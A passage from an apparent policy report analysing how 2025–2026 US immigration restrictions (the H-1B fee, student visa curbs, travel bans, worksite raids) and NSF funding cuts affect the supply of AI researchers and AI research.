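By a rough calculation, the fee could explain the whole decline in registrations, which was about 132,000. The Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favors lower immigration, assumed in *$100K H-1B Entry Fee Did Not Reduce H-1B Visas* that 54% of candidates in the earlier lottery were already in the United States. The other 46%, about 158,000 people, would have been exposed to the fee. But many of them were probably applying for lower-paid jobs at outsourcing companies, which the wage rule also discouraged, so the two effects cannot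 be separated using the totals.

The decline did not necessarily reduce the number of visas, because 211,600 registrations were still two and a half times the cap. The Center for Immigration Studies argued that the fee mainly improved the odds for everyone else. The earlier lottery had about 25 visas for every 100 registrations, and the later one had about 40. The share of winners with US advanced degrees rose from 57% to 71.5%, and only 17.7% of the selected registrations were at the lowest wage level, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals.

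This probably helped frontier labs. If Anthropic wanted to hire an Indian student finishing a PhD at Stanford, it would have owed no fee, its salary offer would probably have given her four lottery entries, and she would have faced fewer competitors than a year earlier. A startup offering a modest salary and many shares would have done worse, since shares generally don't count toward the wage level.

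### The fee compared with three salaries

The fee is the same for every worker, so it matters most where pay is low. The next table uses illustrative salaries and spreads the fee over the three years of a first visa. It assumes each person would come from abroad and need an H-1B.

| Worker | Assumed pay per year | Fee as a share of first-year pay | Fee as a share of three years' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
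| Frontier lab researcher | $1,000,000 | 10% | 3% |
| Startup engineer | $180,000 | 56% | 19% |
| University postdoc | $65,000 | 154% | 51% |

Meta has reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth over $100 million, according to Fortune (2025), and the fee would be at most 0.1% of such a package. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $100,000 on computing and infrastructure about every 80 seconds. If the fee had applied to all of the roughly 50 extra applications in Fortune's count, Anthropic would have owed about $5 million.

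A startup that has raised $3 million spends more than 3% of it on a single $100,000 fee before the engineer starts work. Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, told reporters that the fee would not bother big technology companies but would "kneecap startups". Evidence from earlier visa lotteries supports his concern. A Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond study, which Munis cites, found that companies that won visas between 2020 and 2023 later had more employees and revenue and were more likely to survive.

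Universities can often avoid the fee for postdocs by using the J-1 exchange visa. The J-1 works less well for professors because it is temporary and can require holders to return home for two years before taking a longer-term US job. The fee affected universities first because they hire all year and are exempt from the cap. Foley's *Immigration Now (at Least for a While) Costs Less* (2026) reports that the 20 states told the Boston court the fee had held back university hiring and research. In January 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott made the problem worse in his state by requiring public universities to get written permission from a state agency before sponsoring any H-1B worker. That requirement does not depend on the federal court cases.

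### The administration's case

President Trump argued in the proclamation that employers had used the program to replace Americans with lower-paid foreign workers. Information technology jobs made up 32% of the program in 2003 and more than 65% in recent years, and he cited one study that found employers paid entry-level H-1B workers 36% less. He also cited unemployment rates of 6.1% among recent computer science graduates and 7.5% among recent computer engineering graduates. In his view, a high fee would stop companies from using the visa to save money while still letting them hire "the best of the best".

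A fee could help frontier AI labs compete for a fixed number of visas because it favors the employer who values the worker most, while a random lottery can give a visa to an outsourcing company filling a routine support job instead of a lab hiring a researcher. But the wage-weighted lottery already favors high-paying employers, without charging $100,000 for a worker who happens to live abroad. Whether an employer will pay a flat fee also depends as much on its wealth as on the worker's talent, so an excellent postdoc is more expensive to hire, in relative terms, than an average engineer at Google.

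The evidence that the fee would help American workers is mixed. The proclamation cites a 2017 study by John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales, who estimated that American computer scientists would have earned 2.6% to 5.1% more in 2001 without foreign ones. They also found that immigration had raised the information technology industry's output and lowered its prices. NFAP, which favors more high-skilled immigration, examined the first Trump administration's ban on new H-1B entries during the pandemic and found no increase in job opportunities for US workers.

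### Whether moving talent to rich labs slows the frontier

The leaders of two of the richest AI companies welcomed the fee. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that aligning financial incentives around skilled immigration "seems good". Jensen Huang of Nvidia was also positive, although he later said that his family could not have afforded $100,000 to come to the United States. The fee posed little threat to their companies, which could even gain if smaller rivals stopped bidding for the same people.

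There is good reason to expect the fee to cause little delay at the frontier in 2026 and 2027, because the handful of companies that can afford to train the leading models are also the ones that can most easily pay it. The hiring data are consistent with this. If an engineer who would have joined a small software company goes to OpenAI instead, the economy may lose a useful product while the leading models improve slightly faster.

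The argument is weaker if the engineer never comes to the United States. A startup that can't pay the fee may hire an American, hire someone in Bangalore or leave the job empty, and none of these brings a foreign engineer to OpenAI. The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026) reported that some technology companies were expanding overseas, including in India, as visa rules changed. Labs can also hire abroad, which helps them maintain their pace but moves some of the work out of the United States.

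It also assumes that today's leading labs will produce the important ideas themselves. Anthropic was a startup in 2021, and future competitors may begin with much less money than it had. Universities supply new methods and most of the people who develop them further. If the fee kept a university from hiring a machine learning professor in late 2025, the doctoral students she would have recruited the next year would have finished in about 2031 or 2032, so 2026 visa application counts could not capture that loss.

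## Student visas, travel bans and the inflow of AI researchers

People on temporary visas earned 61% of the computer science doctorates that US universities awarded in 2024, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). Restrictions on student visas therefore affect whom AI labs can hire several years later. The number of new foreign students fell by about 30% between 2024 and 2026. In the first year, the decline was mostly in master's programs, while foreign doctoral enrollment rose slightly. The restrictions had probably cost frontier labs few researchers by December 2026, and most of any loss would come after 2027.

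### Which restrictions took effect

The State Department stopped scheduling new student visa interviews on May 27, 2025, in the season when most students apply for the autumn. It resumed on June 18 and began asking applicants to make their social media accounts public for officers to review. Consulates then faced a backlog and needed more time for each case. They issued 35.6% fewer student visas ahead of the autumn semester than a year earlier, according to *New Student Visas Dropped 35.6% Last Summer* (2026) by NAICU, an association of private colleges.

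| Measure | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Termination of students' immigration records | March and April 2025 | Mostly reversed from April 25, 2025, after lawsuits |
| Pause in student visa interviews | May 27 to June 18, 2025 | Over; social media checks continue |
| Plan to revoke Chinese students' visas | May 28, 2025 | No mass revocation followed |
| Entry ban on new foreign students at Harvard | June 4, 2025 | Blocked by a judge the same month |
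| Travel bans | June 9, 2025; expanded January 1, 2026 | In effect for 39 countries |
| Pause in immigrant visas for 75 countries | January 2026 | Struck down in August 2026 |
| Four-year limit on student stays | Issued July 2026 | Struck down on November 16, 2026 |
| Fee for work after graduation | Proposed October 2026 | Not final |

In spring 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) terminated more than 4,000 records in SEVIS, the federal database of foreign students, in some cases over minor or dismissed police matters. A student without an active record can lose the right to study and work. Students sued across the country, and the government began restoring the records after judges repeatedly ruled against it. The State Department separately revoked more than 6,000 student visas by August 2025, though it reinstated some, as the Dallas Observer reported. Immigration agents also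 arrested some students over political speech, according to Axios' *International student enrollment dips in U.S., report says* (2025).

The 6,000 revoked visas equal about 0.5% of the number of foreign students in the country. The revocations probably did more harm by discouraging applicants than by removing students.

In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, including those of students in critical fields, which would very likely have covered AI. President Trump then changed course during trade talks with China, and in August he said the United States would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number it had. A 2020 order, which the Biden administration kept, still bars Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions that support China's military.

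The travel bans have lasted longer. The June 2025 ban covered 19 countries, and that December President Trump added 20 more, along with people traveling on Palestinian Authority documents (Council on Foreign Relations, *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*). The administration's stated reasons include poor vetting by foreign governments and high rates of visa overstays. In June 2026 a judge ruled against policies aimed at immigrants from the 39 countries (The National, *US judge rejects Trump policies aimed at immigrants from 39 countries*, 2026), but the entry ban remained in force. It was still preventing Cubans from getting student visas that November (Fonseca, *US Visa Curbs on Cubans Remain in Force*, 2026).

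Of the countries under the travel ban, Iran probably matters most for AI, because it sends many doctoral students in engineering and computing. *International enrollment in American higher ed declined in 2025* (Alexander, 2026) reports that student visas for Iranians fell by more than 90% in 2025, from over 3,000 the year before. The ban covers neither China nor India, which together supply 44% of foreign doctoral students in science and engineering.

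The four-year limit could have done the most damage to doctoral programs. Foreign students can normally stay as long as they remain enrolled and follow the rules. The new rule would have required most of them to apply for an extension after four years, before a typical computer science doctorate ends. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said the change would stop students from exploiting loopholes by extending their studies.

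Judge F. Dennis Saylor in Massachusetts blocked the rule in September 2026 and struck it down in November. Rahman reported in *Judge Strikes Down Trump's New Visa Limit on Foreign Students* that Saylor found the rule arbitrary and beyond the department's authority. The rule may still have discouraged applicants. In the Council of Graduate Schools' August 2026 survey brief, *Status of International Graduate Students in the United States*, 78% of institutions expected it to reduce foreign applications.

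### Enrollment in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed count of international students comes from the Institute of International Education (IIE), a nonprofit that surveys colleges each year. The first column of the table shows the full 2025/26 academic year, from IIE's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (2026). The second shows results from an early survey for autumn 2026, reported in *Fewer students are traveling from abroad to study at US universities* (Hollingsworth, 2026). Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets foreign students work in their field, usually after they graduate.

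| Group | Change in 2025/26 | Change in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All foreign students, including those on OPT | −3% | −9% |
| New foreign students | −18% | −15% |
| Foreign graduate students | −13% | −15% |
| People on OPT | +14% | −6% |

The number of new international students in the US fell 18% in fall 2025 and another 15% in fall 2026, leaving it about 30% below its 2024 level. The 15% figure is preliminary and comes from 809 institutions, according to UPI's *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026). The equivalent survey a year earlier covered colleges with 63% of the country's foreign students and found a 17% drop (IIE's *Four Things To Know About the Fall 2025 Snapshot* (2025)), close to the final 18%.

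The size of the drop in graduate students is less certain. The National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrollment records from colleges, found a 5.9% decline in autumn 2025, less than half IIE's figure for the year, Higher Ed Dive reported. The two organizations cover different groups of colleges and may classify students differently, but both found a decline.

Visas fell more than new enrollment did, partly because IIE counts any international student in their first year at a particular college as new. An Indian student who finishes a bachelor's degree in Ohio and starts a master's in Texas counts as new but may not need another visa. Visa figures are therefore a better measure of arrivals from abroad.

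IIE found that the number of foreign master's students fell by 22% in 2025/26, while the number of doctoral students rose by 3%. The National Science Board found in federal records that foreign master's enrollment in science and engineering fell by 24% in autumn 2025, with little change at other levels. It also found that nearly all of that drop came from India. Indian master's enrollment fell by 39% and Chinese enrollment by 8%, while enrollment from all other countries combined rose by 9%.

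The swing was most extreme in computer science, where about 21,000 Indians were studying for master's degrees in 2020, 94,000 in 2023 and 43,000 in 2025. Part of the decline was the end of a post-pandemic boom, and foreign master's enrollment in science and engineering had already fallen slightly in 2024. But student visas for Indians fell well below their level before the boom. Consulates issued 60% fewer in the summer of 2025 than in the summer of 2017, according to a Center for Immigration Studies analysis in the Washington Examiner's *Dramatic decline in visas issued to Chinese and Indian students under Trump* (2026).

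The doctoral total could have held steady even if fewer new students had enrolled, because new entrants make up only about a fifth of doctoral students. If 15% fewer had started in autumn 2025, the total would have fallen by only about 3%, and a larger class from an earlier year could have offset that. The Council of Graduate Schools found that foreign applications and admission offers for autumn 2026 fell for doctoral programs too, though by less than for master's programs.

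Many colleges had hoped that students who missed autumn 2025 would arrive late. Nearly three-quarters let admitted students defer to spring 2026, and more than half let them defer to autumn 2026, according to IIE. The further 15% drop in autumn 2026 suggests that late arrivals were too few to offset the decline in other students.

Colleges mostly blamed the government for the 2026 drop. In the IIE survey, 88% cited the visa application process and 70% cited travel restrictions. They also cited the cost of a US degree and competition from other countries. Some doctoral programs had fewer funded places after the cuts to federal research grants. IIE surveyed colleges rather than the students who stayed away, and colleges have a financial reason to oppose the restrictions.

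The losses were also uneven between universities. Cleveland State University enrolled 828 foreign students in autumn 2026, down 46% in two years, and fewer than 50 of them were new. Universities like this rely on master's students who pay full tuition. The universities that supply most frontier researchers, such as Stanford and Berkeley, can fill places with the many applicants they would otherwise reject, so they may lose some of their first choices without enrolling fewer students.

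### From a student visa to a frontier lab

The leading labs rely heavily on foreign-trained talent. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied authors at a major AI conference in 2022, found that 38% of the top researchers at US institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, compared with 37% in the United States. Many of the Chinese graduates had come to the US for a master's or doctorate and stayed to work.

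| Step | Typical length | Restriction of 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Student visa | Weeks or months | Interview pause, social media checks, travel bans |
| Master's degree or doctorate | 2 years or 5–6 years | Four-year limit (struck down) |
| OPT | 1 year, plus 2 in many technical fields | $70,000 fee (proposed) |
| H-1B visa | 3 years, renewable once | $100,000 fee (blocked) |
| Permanent residence | Often 1–2 years, but decades for some Indians | 75-country visa pause (struck down) |

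Students who could not start a master's degree in autumn 2025 would have graduated in 2027, and those who could not start a doctorate would have finished in 2030 or 2031. The loss of doctoral students would affect the labs somewhat earlier, because many intern at AI companies and publish useful papers in their second or third year. Even so, almost none of the students who stayed away in 2025 would have been working full-time on a frontier model by the end of 2026.

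The number of foreign graduates available for work rose at first because the large classes of 2022 to 2024 were finishing their degrees. IIE counted 335,785 people on OPT in 2025/26, 14% more than a year earlier. The 6% decline in autumn 2026 was the first sign that this supply was shrinking.

In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) proposed a fee that could affect the labs much sooner than the restrictions on new students. The fee would be $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one. Schools would have to pay it, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration proposes $70,000 fee for int'l students to work in US* (2026). A university would pay $100,000 for a computer science graduate who worked for the full three years.

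About 195,000 graduates were in their first year of OPT in 2025/26. If that many started in a year, their schools would owe $13.6 billion. Few universities could pay their share, so many would probably stop approving OPT or pass the cost to the student or employer. As with the H-1B fee, a frontier lab could easily afford this, but a small startup or a graduate with debts might not be able to. The fee would also apply to students already in the country, including doctoral students due to finish in 2027.

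The department argues that OPT is a source of cheap foreign labor and that the fee would reduce fraud and protect American workers. The program does give employers a tax advantage, since neither they nor most student visa holders pay Social Security and Medicare taxes on the wages. But a flat fee is a poor way to correct this, because it would cost far more than the tax saved on most salaries. It would also deter students from enrolling. *New Data Show Significant Declines in International Student Enrollment* cites a survey in which 54% of current foreign students said they would not have enrolled without OPT.

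The fee was still a proposal in mid-November 2026, and opponents are likely to sue if the department finalizes it. A second federal judge blocked the comparable H-1B fee in late September, according to Xinhua's *U.S. gov't proposes 70,000-USD fees for int'l student work program* (2026).

### The 89% drop in the AI Index

The enrollment figures show a much smaller change than a widely repeated statistic about AI researchers. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field by the Stanford University institute HAI, reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89% since 2017 and 80% "in the last year alone".

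Roughly half of the fall in the inflow since 2017 came before the latest year. For every 100 people who moved in 2017, 11 moved in the latest year. That was an 80% drop from the year before, so about 55 must have moved that year, about 45% below the 2017 level. The Next Web (2026) reported instead that 80% of the decline since 2017 had occurred in the last year, which would have left the inflow only 18% below its 2017 level a year earlier.

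The headline also seems to describe the wrong quantity. The percentages probably describe net flow (the number of people who moved to a country minus the number who left), not the number of people "moving to the United States". The chapter's migration chart shows net flow, and Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) repeats the 89% next to what appears to be the same chart. The figures come from Zeki, a data company that uses research papers, data repositories and new models to identify AI talent outside China.

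The chapter gives US net flow for only two years, as 12-month averages. The other two figures below follow from the percentages, if those percentages refer to this series.

| Year | US net flow | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 236 | Calculated from the 89% drop |
| 2022 | 324.6 | Reported peak |
| 2024 | About 130 | Calculated from the 80% drop |
| 2025 | 26.0 | Reported |

On these figures, net flow was higher in 2022 than in 2017, then fell about 60% in two years under President Biden. The technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023 and the end of a post-pandemic surge in moves may have contributed. The 2025 restrictions can explain at most the last part of the fall.

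Net flow can fall much faster than arrivals. If 300 researchers arrive one year and 170 leave, the country gains 130. If 240 arrive the next year and 214 leave, it gains only 26. Net flow has fallen by 80%, although arrivals fell by only 20%. Without separate figures for arrivals and departures, nobody can tell whether the United States attracted far fewer researchers in 2025 or lost more of those it had.

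The numbers are small in either case. If the averages are monthly, the United States gained about 310 people in 2025, compared with about 3,900 in the 12 months up to the 2022 peak. The difference of about 3,600 people is roughly 1.6% of the 220,520 AI authors and inventors Zeki counted in the country in 2025. The method probably misses most foreign students, who usually arrive before they publish a paper or release a model. A student who comes from Mumbai at 22 and publishes at 25 would appear in the data as new American talent, not as a migrant.

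### Whether late data exaggerate the last year

The latest year is the least reliable in any dataset built from public information about people's careers. A researcher who moves to California in October may not update an online profile until spring, and a first paper from the new employer could take longer. If the 2025 data missed half of the moves in each direction, the true net flow would be 52, and the one-year drop would be 60%. The drop would be 23% only if the data missed about three-quarters of the moves.

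Other countries' figures offer a partial check. India's net outflow was only 16.9 in 2025, on a chart whose scale runs to 350, so its flow appears to have shrunk toward zero as well. Either missing data or a real drop in the number of Indians moving to the United States would produce that pattern. Late updates explain Canada's change from a strong inflow around 2020 to a small net outflow less well, because missing data would not normally reverse the direction of a flow. A revised 2025 figure in the next edition of the AI Index could settle the matter.

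Visa records don't have this problem, because consulates count each visa when they issue it. According to Alexander, they issued 23% fewer student visas in 2025 than in 2024, including 57% fewer to students from India and 28% fewer to students from China. These records cover every field of study, and most recipients will never work in AI, so they don't rule out a larger fall among established researchers. But they make an 80% fall in arrivals seem unlikely. The evidence is consistent with a large decline in AI immigration that began before 2025 and became steeper that year.

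### Are researchers already in the country leaving?

Most foreign scientists who earn doctorates in the United States stay. The National Science Board reported that about 73% of those who graduated between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country in 2023, as were 68% of those who graduated between 2012 and 2014. The five-year stay rate was between 75% and 80% in computing and mathematics. For Chinese graduates in all science and engineering fields, the rate was about 84% after both five and ten years.

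Some Chinese students take valuable knowledge home, and a few have stolen secrets, which is the security argument for keeping them out. But if five in six Chinese doctoral graduates stay in the US for at least a decade, turning them away deprives American labs of many more researchers than it denies to Chinese labs. Some of those who can't come will do their doctorates in Beijing or Shanghai instead, which helps Chinese labs. A narrow ban on applicants with military ties avoids most of this loss.

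The stay rates end in 2023, so they can't show any reaction to the 2025 restrictions. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working at US institutions in 2019. In late 2025, 87 of them still were. That is a high rate over six years that included the pandemic and the first months of the new restrictions. But the sample is small, and people with senior jobs and permanent residence have the least reason to leave.

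In March 2025, 75% of the more than 1,600 scientists who answered a *Nature* poll said they were considering leaving the United States. The respondents chose to take part, worked in many fields and were mostly reacting to funding cuts as well as immigration policy. Moving is also much harder than considering it, especially for AI researchers, whose jobs abroad may pay a fraction of a California salary. So far there is little sign of researchers leaving the frontier labs in large numbers.

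### Raids on construction sites

Immigration enforcement can also affect AI through the people who build data centers and chip factories. On September 4, 2025, federal agents raided a battery factory that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building near Savannah, Georgia. They detained 475 people, including more than 300 South Koreans, many of whom had come to install and adjust machines. After about a week in detention, nearly all the Koreans flew home on a chartered plane.

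Many of the workers had entered on short-term business visas or under the visa waiver program. The US authorities said they were working illegally, while lawyers for some of them argued that the rules allowed foreign specialists to install imported equipment. Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, expected the raid to delay the factory by at least two to three months. The factory was to make batteries for electric cars, so the delay had no direct effect on AI.

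A similar raid on a chip factory could be more damaging. New factories depend on engineers who have installed the same machines elsewhere, often in Taiwan or South Korea. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory by about a year, citing a shortage of workers who could install the equipment. It brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. If agents had detained those technicians, few Americans could have replaced them.

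The administration seems to have recognized this risk. After the Georgia raid, President Trump said foreign companies should bring in experts to train American workers. By the end of September 2025, US officials had confirmed to South Korea that its companies could use short-term business visas to install, service and repair equipment. This fixed the most urgent problem for foreign factory builders but did not create a new visa for longer assignments.

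Data center construction relies less on visiting specialists but needs large crews. Immigrants make up about a quarter of US construction workers and around 40% in Texas, where companies are building several of the largest AI sites. In a summer 2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, 28% of construction firms said immigration enforcement had affected them in the previous six months. Only 5% reported that agents had visited a site, while 20% said subcontractors had lost workers.

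No developer appears to have publicly blamed an immigration raid for a delay to a data center or chip factory. Small delays could easily have gone unreported, since companies rarely explain why a site opened a few weeks late. But spending on data center buildings kept growing fast, so any shortage of workers did not stop the expansion. Data center construction is also less exposed to such shortages than homebuilding, because developers can pay more and because much of the skilled labor is electrical work, where immigrants hold a smaller share of jobs than in roofing or drywall.

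## Cuts to federal science funding

The White House asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by more than half for 2026, and again for 2027. Congress cut it by 3% for 2026 and had not settled the 2027 budget by early December 2026. The NSF still made far fewer new grants than usual. By July 2026, it had made 43% fewer new computing grants than its recent average, so universities had received much less new research money than one would expect from a 3% cut.

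### What the White House requested and what Congress provided

Congress sets each agency's budget by fiscal year, which starts on October 1 of the previous calendar year. NSF then divides most of its research money among directorates, each covering a group of fields. Its computing directorate, CISE, supports nearly 80% of federally funded computing research at universities, according to *Cuts to NSF and CISE Directorate Jeopardize American Leadership in Computing* by CRA, which represents university computing departments and industry laboratories.

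| Budget (millions of dollars) | 2024 | Requested for 2026 | Provided for 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 9,060 | 3,903 | 8,750 | 3,963 |
| NSF's computing directorate | 989 | 346 | About 840–940 (estimate) | 346 |

Most of these figures come from NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* and *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). The 2027 request excludes $900 million for an Antarctic research ship.

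For 2026, Congress gave NSF 124% more than the White House had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. Congress gave the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research, $19.6 billion more than requested. NIH's budget rose 1% from 2025.

Congress also directed that no NSF directorate should lose more than 5% compared with 2024, according to COSSA's *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). The instruction was in a report accompanying the law, which agencies usually follow but aren't legally bound by. The science policy consultant Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, found that NSF had nonetheless cut all six of its traditional research directorates, including computing, by more than 5%. Together they lost $860 million, or 16%. A newer directorate that turns research into products gained about a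 third of that amount.

Widder's figures for biology, geosciences, engineering and the social sciences account for all but about $210 million of the total loss. The computing directorate shared that remainder with the larger directorate for mathematics and physical sciences, so computing's cut was probably between 5% and 15%, far less than the 65% the White House had requested.

### Canceled grants

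NSF began canceling active grants on April 18, 2025. By May 21 it had canceled more than 1,600, worth about $1.5 billion, according to EHN's *NSF grant funding falls by half as Trump administration slashes science budgets*, a summary of New York Times reporting. Researchers had probably already spent part of that money. The number of canceled grants passed 1,700 by the end of May, according to AERA, an association of education researchers.

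Most of the canceled grants were for science education and diversity programs. Granted AI (2026), a company that sells tools to grant applicants, estimated that the computing directorate lost a single-digit percentage of its active awards. The source is weak, but its estimate fits the pattern of cancellations. Within computing, research on online misinformation was at greater risk of cancellation than research on how to train models. In May 2025, an official linked to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of misinformation-related grants to end, according to FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026).

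Courts restored some grants. In June 2025, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ordered NSF and other agencies to reinstate awards to University of California researchers. Two months later, the Supreme Court made such orders harder to win. In a case about NIH grants, it ruled 5–4 that researchers seeking money from canceled awards probably had to sue in a separate court that handles financial claims against the government.

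### Money frozen at particular universities

The administration also froze grants across whole universities, mostly over claims that the universities had tolerated antisemitism or discriminated in admissions. These freezes affected research in every field.

| University | Amount frozen or canceled in 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | About $2.2 billion | Judge ruled the freeze illegal in September 2025; administration appealed |
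| Cornell | About $1 billion, by officials' count | Settlement in November 2025 |
| Northwestern | About $790 million | Settlement in November 2025 |
| UCLA | About $584 million | Judge ordered most of the grants restored in August and September 2025 |
| Brown | About $510 million | Settlement in July 2025 |
| Columbia | About $400 million | Settlement in July 2025 |

The amounts cover several years of spending, and most of the money was for medical research, so their total greatly overstates the loss to computing. Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, which train many AI researchers, avoided such freezes in 2025. The freeze at UCLA stopped about 300 NSF grants, including one for its Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics.

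A less open restriction may have followed. In May 2026, *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto, 2026) reported that NSF might be limiting money to certain universities, for unclear reasons.

### Paying for several years at once

An agency can spend its whole budget and still make fewer new grants if it pays for several years of each grant up front. Suppose an agency has $90 million a year and each grant costs $1 million a year for three years. If it pays one year at a time, it can support 90 grants, of which 30 are new each year. The table shows the effect of switching to paying the full $3 million up front for each new grant while still owing yearly payments on older ones.

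| Year | Owed on older grants | Left for new grants | New grants | Grants running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $60 million | $30 million | 30 | 90 |
| 1 | $60 million | $30 million | 10 | 70 |
| 2 | $30 million | $60 million | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | $0 | $90 million | 30 | 60 |
| 4 | $0 | $90 million | 30 | 80 |
| 5 | $0 | $90 million | 30 | 90 |

The number of new grants recovers by the third year, but by then the agency has made 30 fewer, a full year's worth. A young professor who applies in the first year has a third of the usual chance of winning one. Researchers who do win gain some security, because their funding no longer depends on future budgets.

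NIH provides the best data on this practice. According to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), by the medical school association AAMC, NIH paid about 10% of its new and competitively renewed research project grants up front in 2024, 25% in 2025 and 22% in 2026. NIH spent its full grants budget in both 2025 and 2026, but its total number of awards fell from about 64,000 in 2024 to 56,600 in 2026. Part of that fall is a counting effect, since a prepaid grant doesn't need a new award each year.

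The number of new and competitively renewed NIH grants fell 19% in 2025, then recovered to within 2% of its 2024 level. Congress helped the recovery by capping the money NIH could use for up-front payments in 2026 at the 2025 amount.

The National Science Foundation committed about $8.17 billion in 2025, roughly as much as in 2024, but made fewer new awards, according to an analysis by the journal *Science* that the news site Briefly summarized.

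In 2026, NSF committed less money as well. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reports that by mid-September NSF had made 6,200 grants, compared with 8,600 a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. The money committed fell from $8.1 billion to $6.3 billion. That is a 28% drop in grants since 2025 but a 22% drop in money, so larger awards explain only a small part of the drop in grants.

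*The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (Physics Today, 2026) reports NSF's explanation that the government shutdown of autumn 2025 had delayed its awards and that it was choosing longer, larger grants to reduce paperwork. NSF may only have delayed some of the missing grants, since it can spend its 2026 money until September 2027. But a grant that arrives a year late may not help a doctoral student whose funding ran out in summer 2026.

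Eos' *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets* (2026) points to another possible reason. NSF expanded and accelerated X-Labs, a program Congress had not funded in the 2026 budget. Widder puts the program at $1.5 billion, with $10 million to $50 million a year for each team. Staff told *Science* they suspected money from ordinary research programs was going to X-Labs, but NSF has not explained the transfers. X-Labs could still fund useful AI research, but it would support fewer teams and fewer independent ideas.

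### Staff losses and the 15% cap

NSF needs staff to find reviewers, compare proposals and issue payments. In February 2025 it fired about 10% of its workforce, with significant cuts in the computing directorate, according to CRA. It later rehired about half of those people, but other employees took buyouts. Congress also cut NSF's operating budget from $448 million in 2025 to $355 million in 2026.

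NSF also replaced its 37 divisions with broader sections, which it said would speed up reviews. So far, universities report that reviews have slowed. *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, 2026) cites one university official who said that the university's successful proposals now took an average of 395 days. Agarwal works for the Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities and lobbies for federal science funding.

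A change to indirect costs could have reduced support even for researchers who won grants. These costs cover buildings, equipment and administration, and each university negotiates a rate for them with the government, often between 50% and 60% of a grant's direct costs. In May 2025, NSF limited the rate to 15% for new university grants. If a grant paid $200,000 for students, salaries and travel, a university with a 55% rate would receive another $110,000 for indirect costs. At 15%, it would receive $30,000 and have to find the other $80,000 elsewhere. The real difference would usually be smaller, since the rate doesn't apply to some direct costs, such as tuition.

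The administration argued that the cap would move money from overhead to research and that private foundations often pay 15% or less. With a fixed budget, NSF could fund about a third more grants of this size if each cost $230,000 in total instead of $310,000. But universities would still have to pay for the overhead. An AI laboratory needs cooled rooms, electricity and technicians for its computers, and a university that can't afford these may turn down the grant or admit fewer students.

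The cap had little direct effect because Judge Indira Talwani in Boston struck it down on June 20, 2025, less than seven weeks after it began. Courts also blocked similar caps at NIH, the Energy Department and the Defense Department. The cap still made it harder for universities to plan, since few could safely hire staff on income the government was trying to cut.

### Computing and AI research

In January 2026, seven computing societies thanked congressional leaders for protecting research money, in CASC's *Joint Society Thank You to Appropriators Jan 2026* (2026). By July 5, however, NSF's computing directorate had made 474 grants since the fiscal year began, compared with an average of 838 by that point in 2021–2024, according to Agarwal. This 43% drop was smaller than the 63% drop across NSF. The agency made many awards later in the summer, so computing's drop for the full year may be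 smaller.

Agarwal also reported that major universities were supporting and admitting fewer doctoral students in key scientific fields, but gave no separate figure for computer science. A computing professor may cut admissions well before her money runs out, because she usually expects to support a new student for five or six years and NSF research grants last about three. If she can't count on winning the next grant, she may admit nobody. Universities can cover short gaps with their own money, but many told the association that these funds were running out.

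NSF pays for only about 4% of science and engineering graduate students nationwide, but its share is probably larger in computing, where it provides most of the federal money. In 2026, its main doctoral fellowship went to a record 2,599 people, up from 1,500 the year before. NSF stopped accepting applications from second-year graduate students, according to Scientific American, so some students lost their last chance to apply. The extra 1,100 fellowships help students wherever they study, but they don't pay for the equipment or postdocs that a research grant also covers.

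Several large AI programs survived or grew:

- NSF has continued the National AI Research Institutes, which bring together universities, companies and agencies. In July 2025 it and its partners announced $100 million for five of them.
- The National AI Research Resource gives academics access to computers, data and models. It began as a pilot in 2024, and NSF plans to make it permanent.
- NSF committed $75 million in August 2025 to a project to build open AI models for science, led by the nonprofit Ai2. Nvidia added $77 million.
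- Construction continues on a national supercomputing facility led by the University of Texas, for which NSF requested $81 million in 2027.

Shared computers are valuable because few universities can buy enough chips to test ideas on large models. But they help only if someone pays the researchers who use them. If a university gains access to a new supercomputer but has fewer doctoral students, it may run larger experiments while exploring fewer ideas.

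### The administration's case

The White House defended DOGE's role in the cancellations by saying DOGE was carrying out President Trump's order against diversity programs, according to FedScoop. That can explain many of the canceled grants, but not a proposal to cut the whole computing directorate by 63% in 2027.

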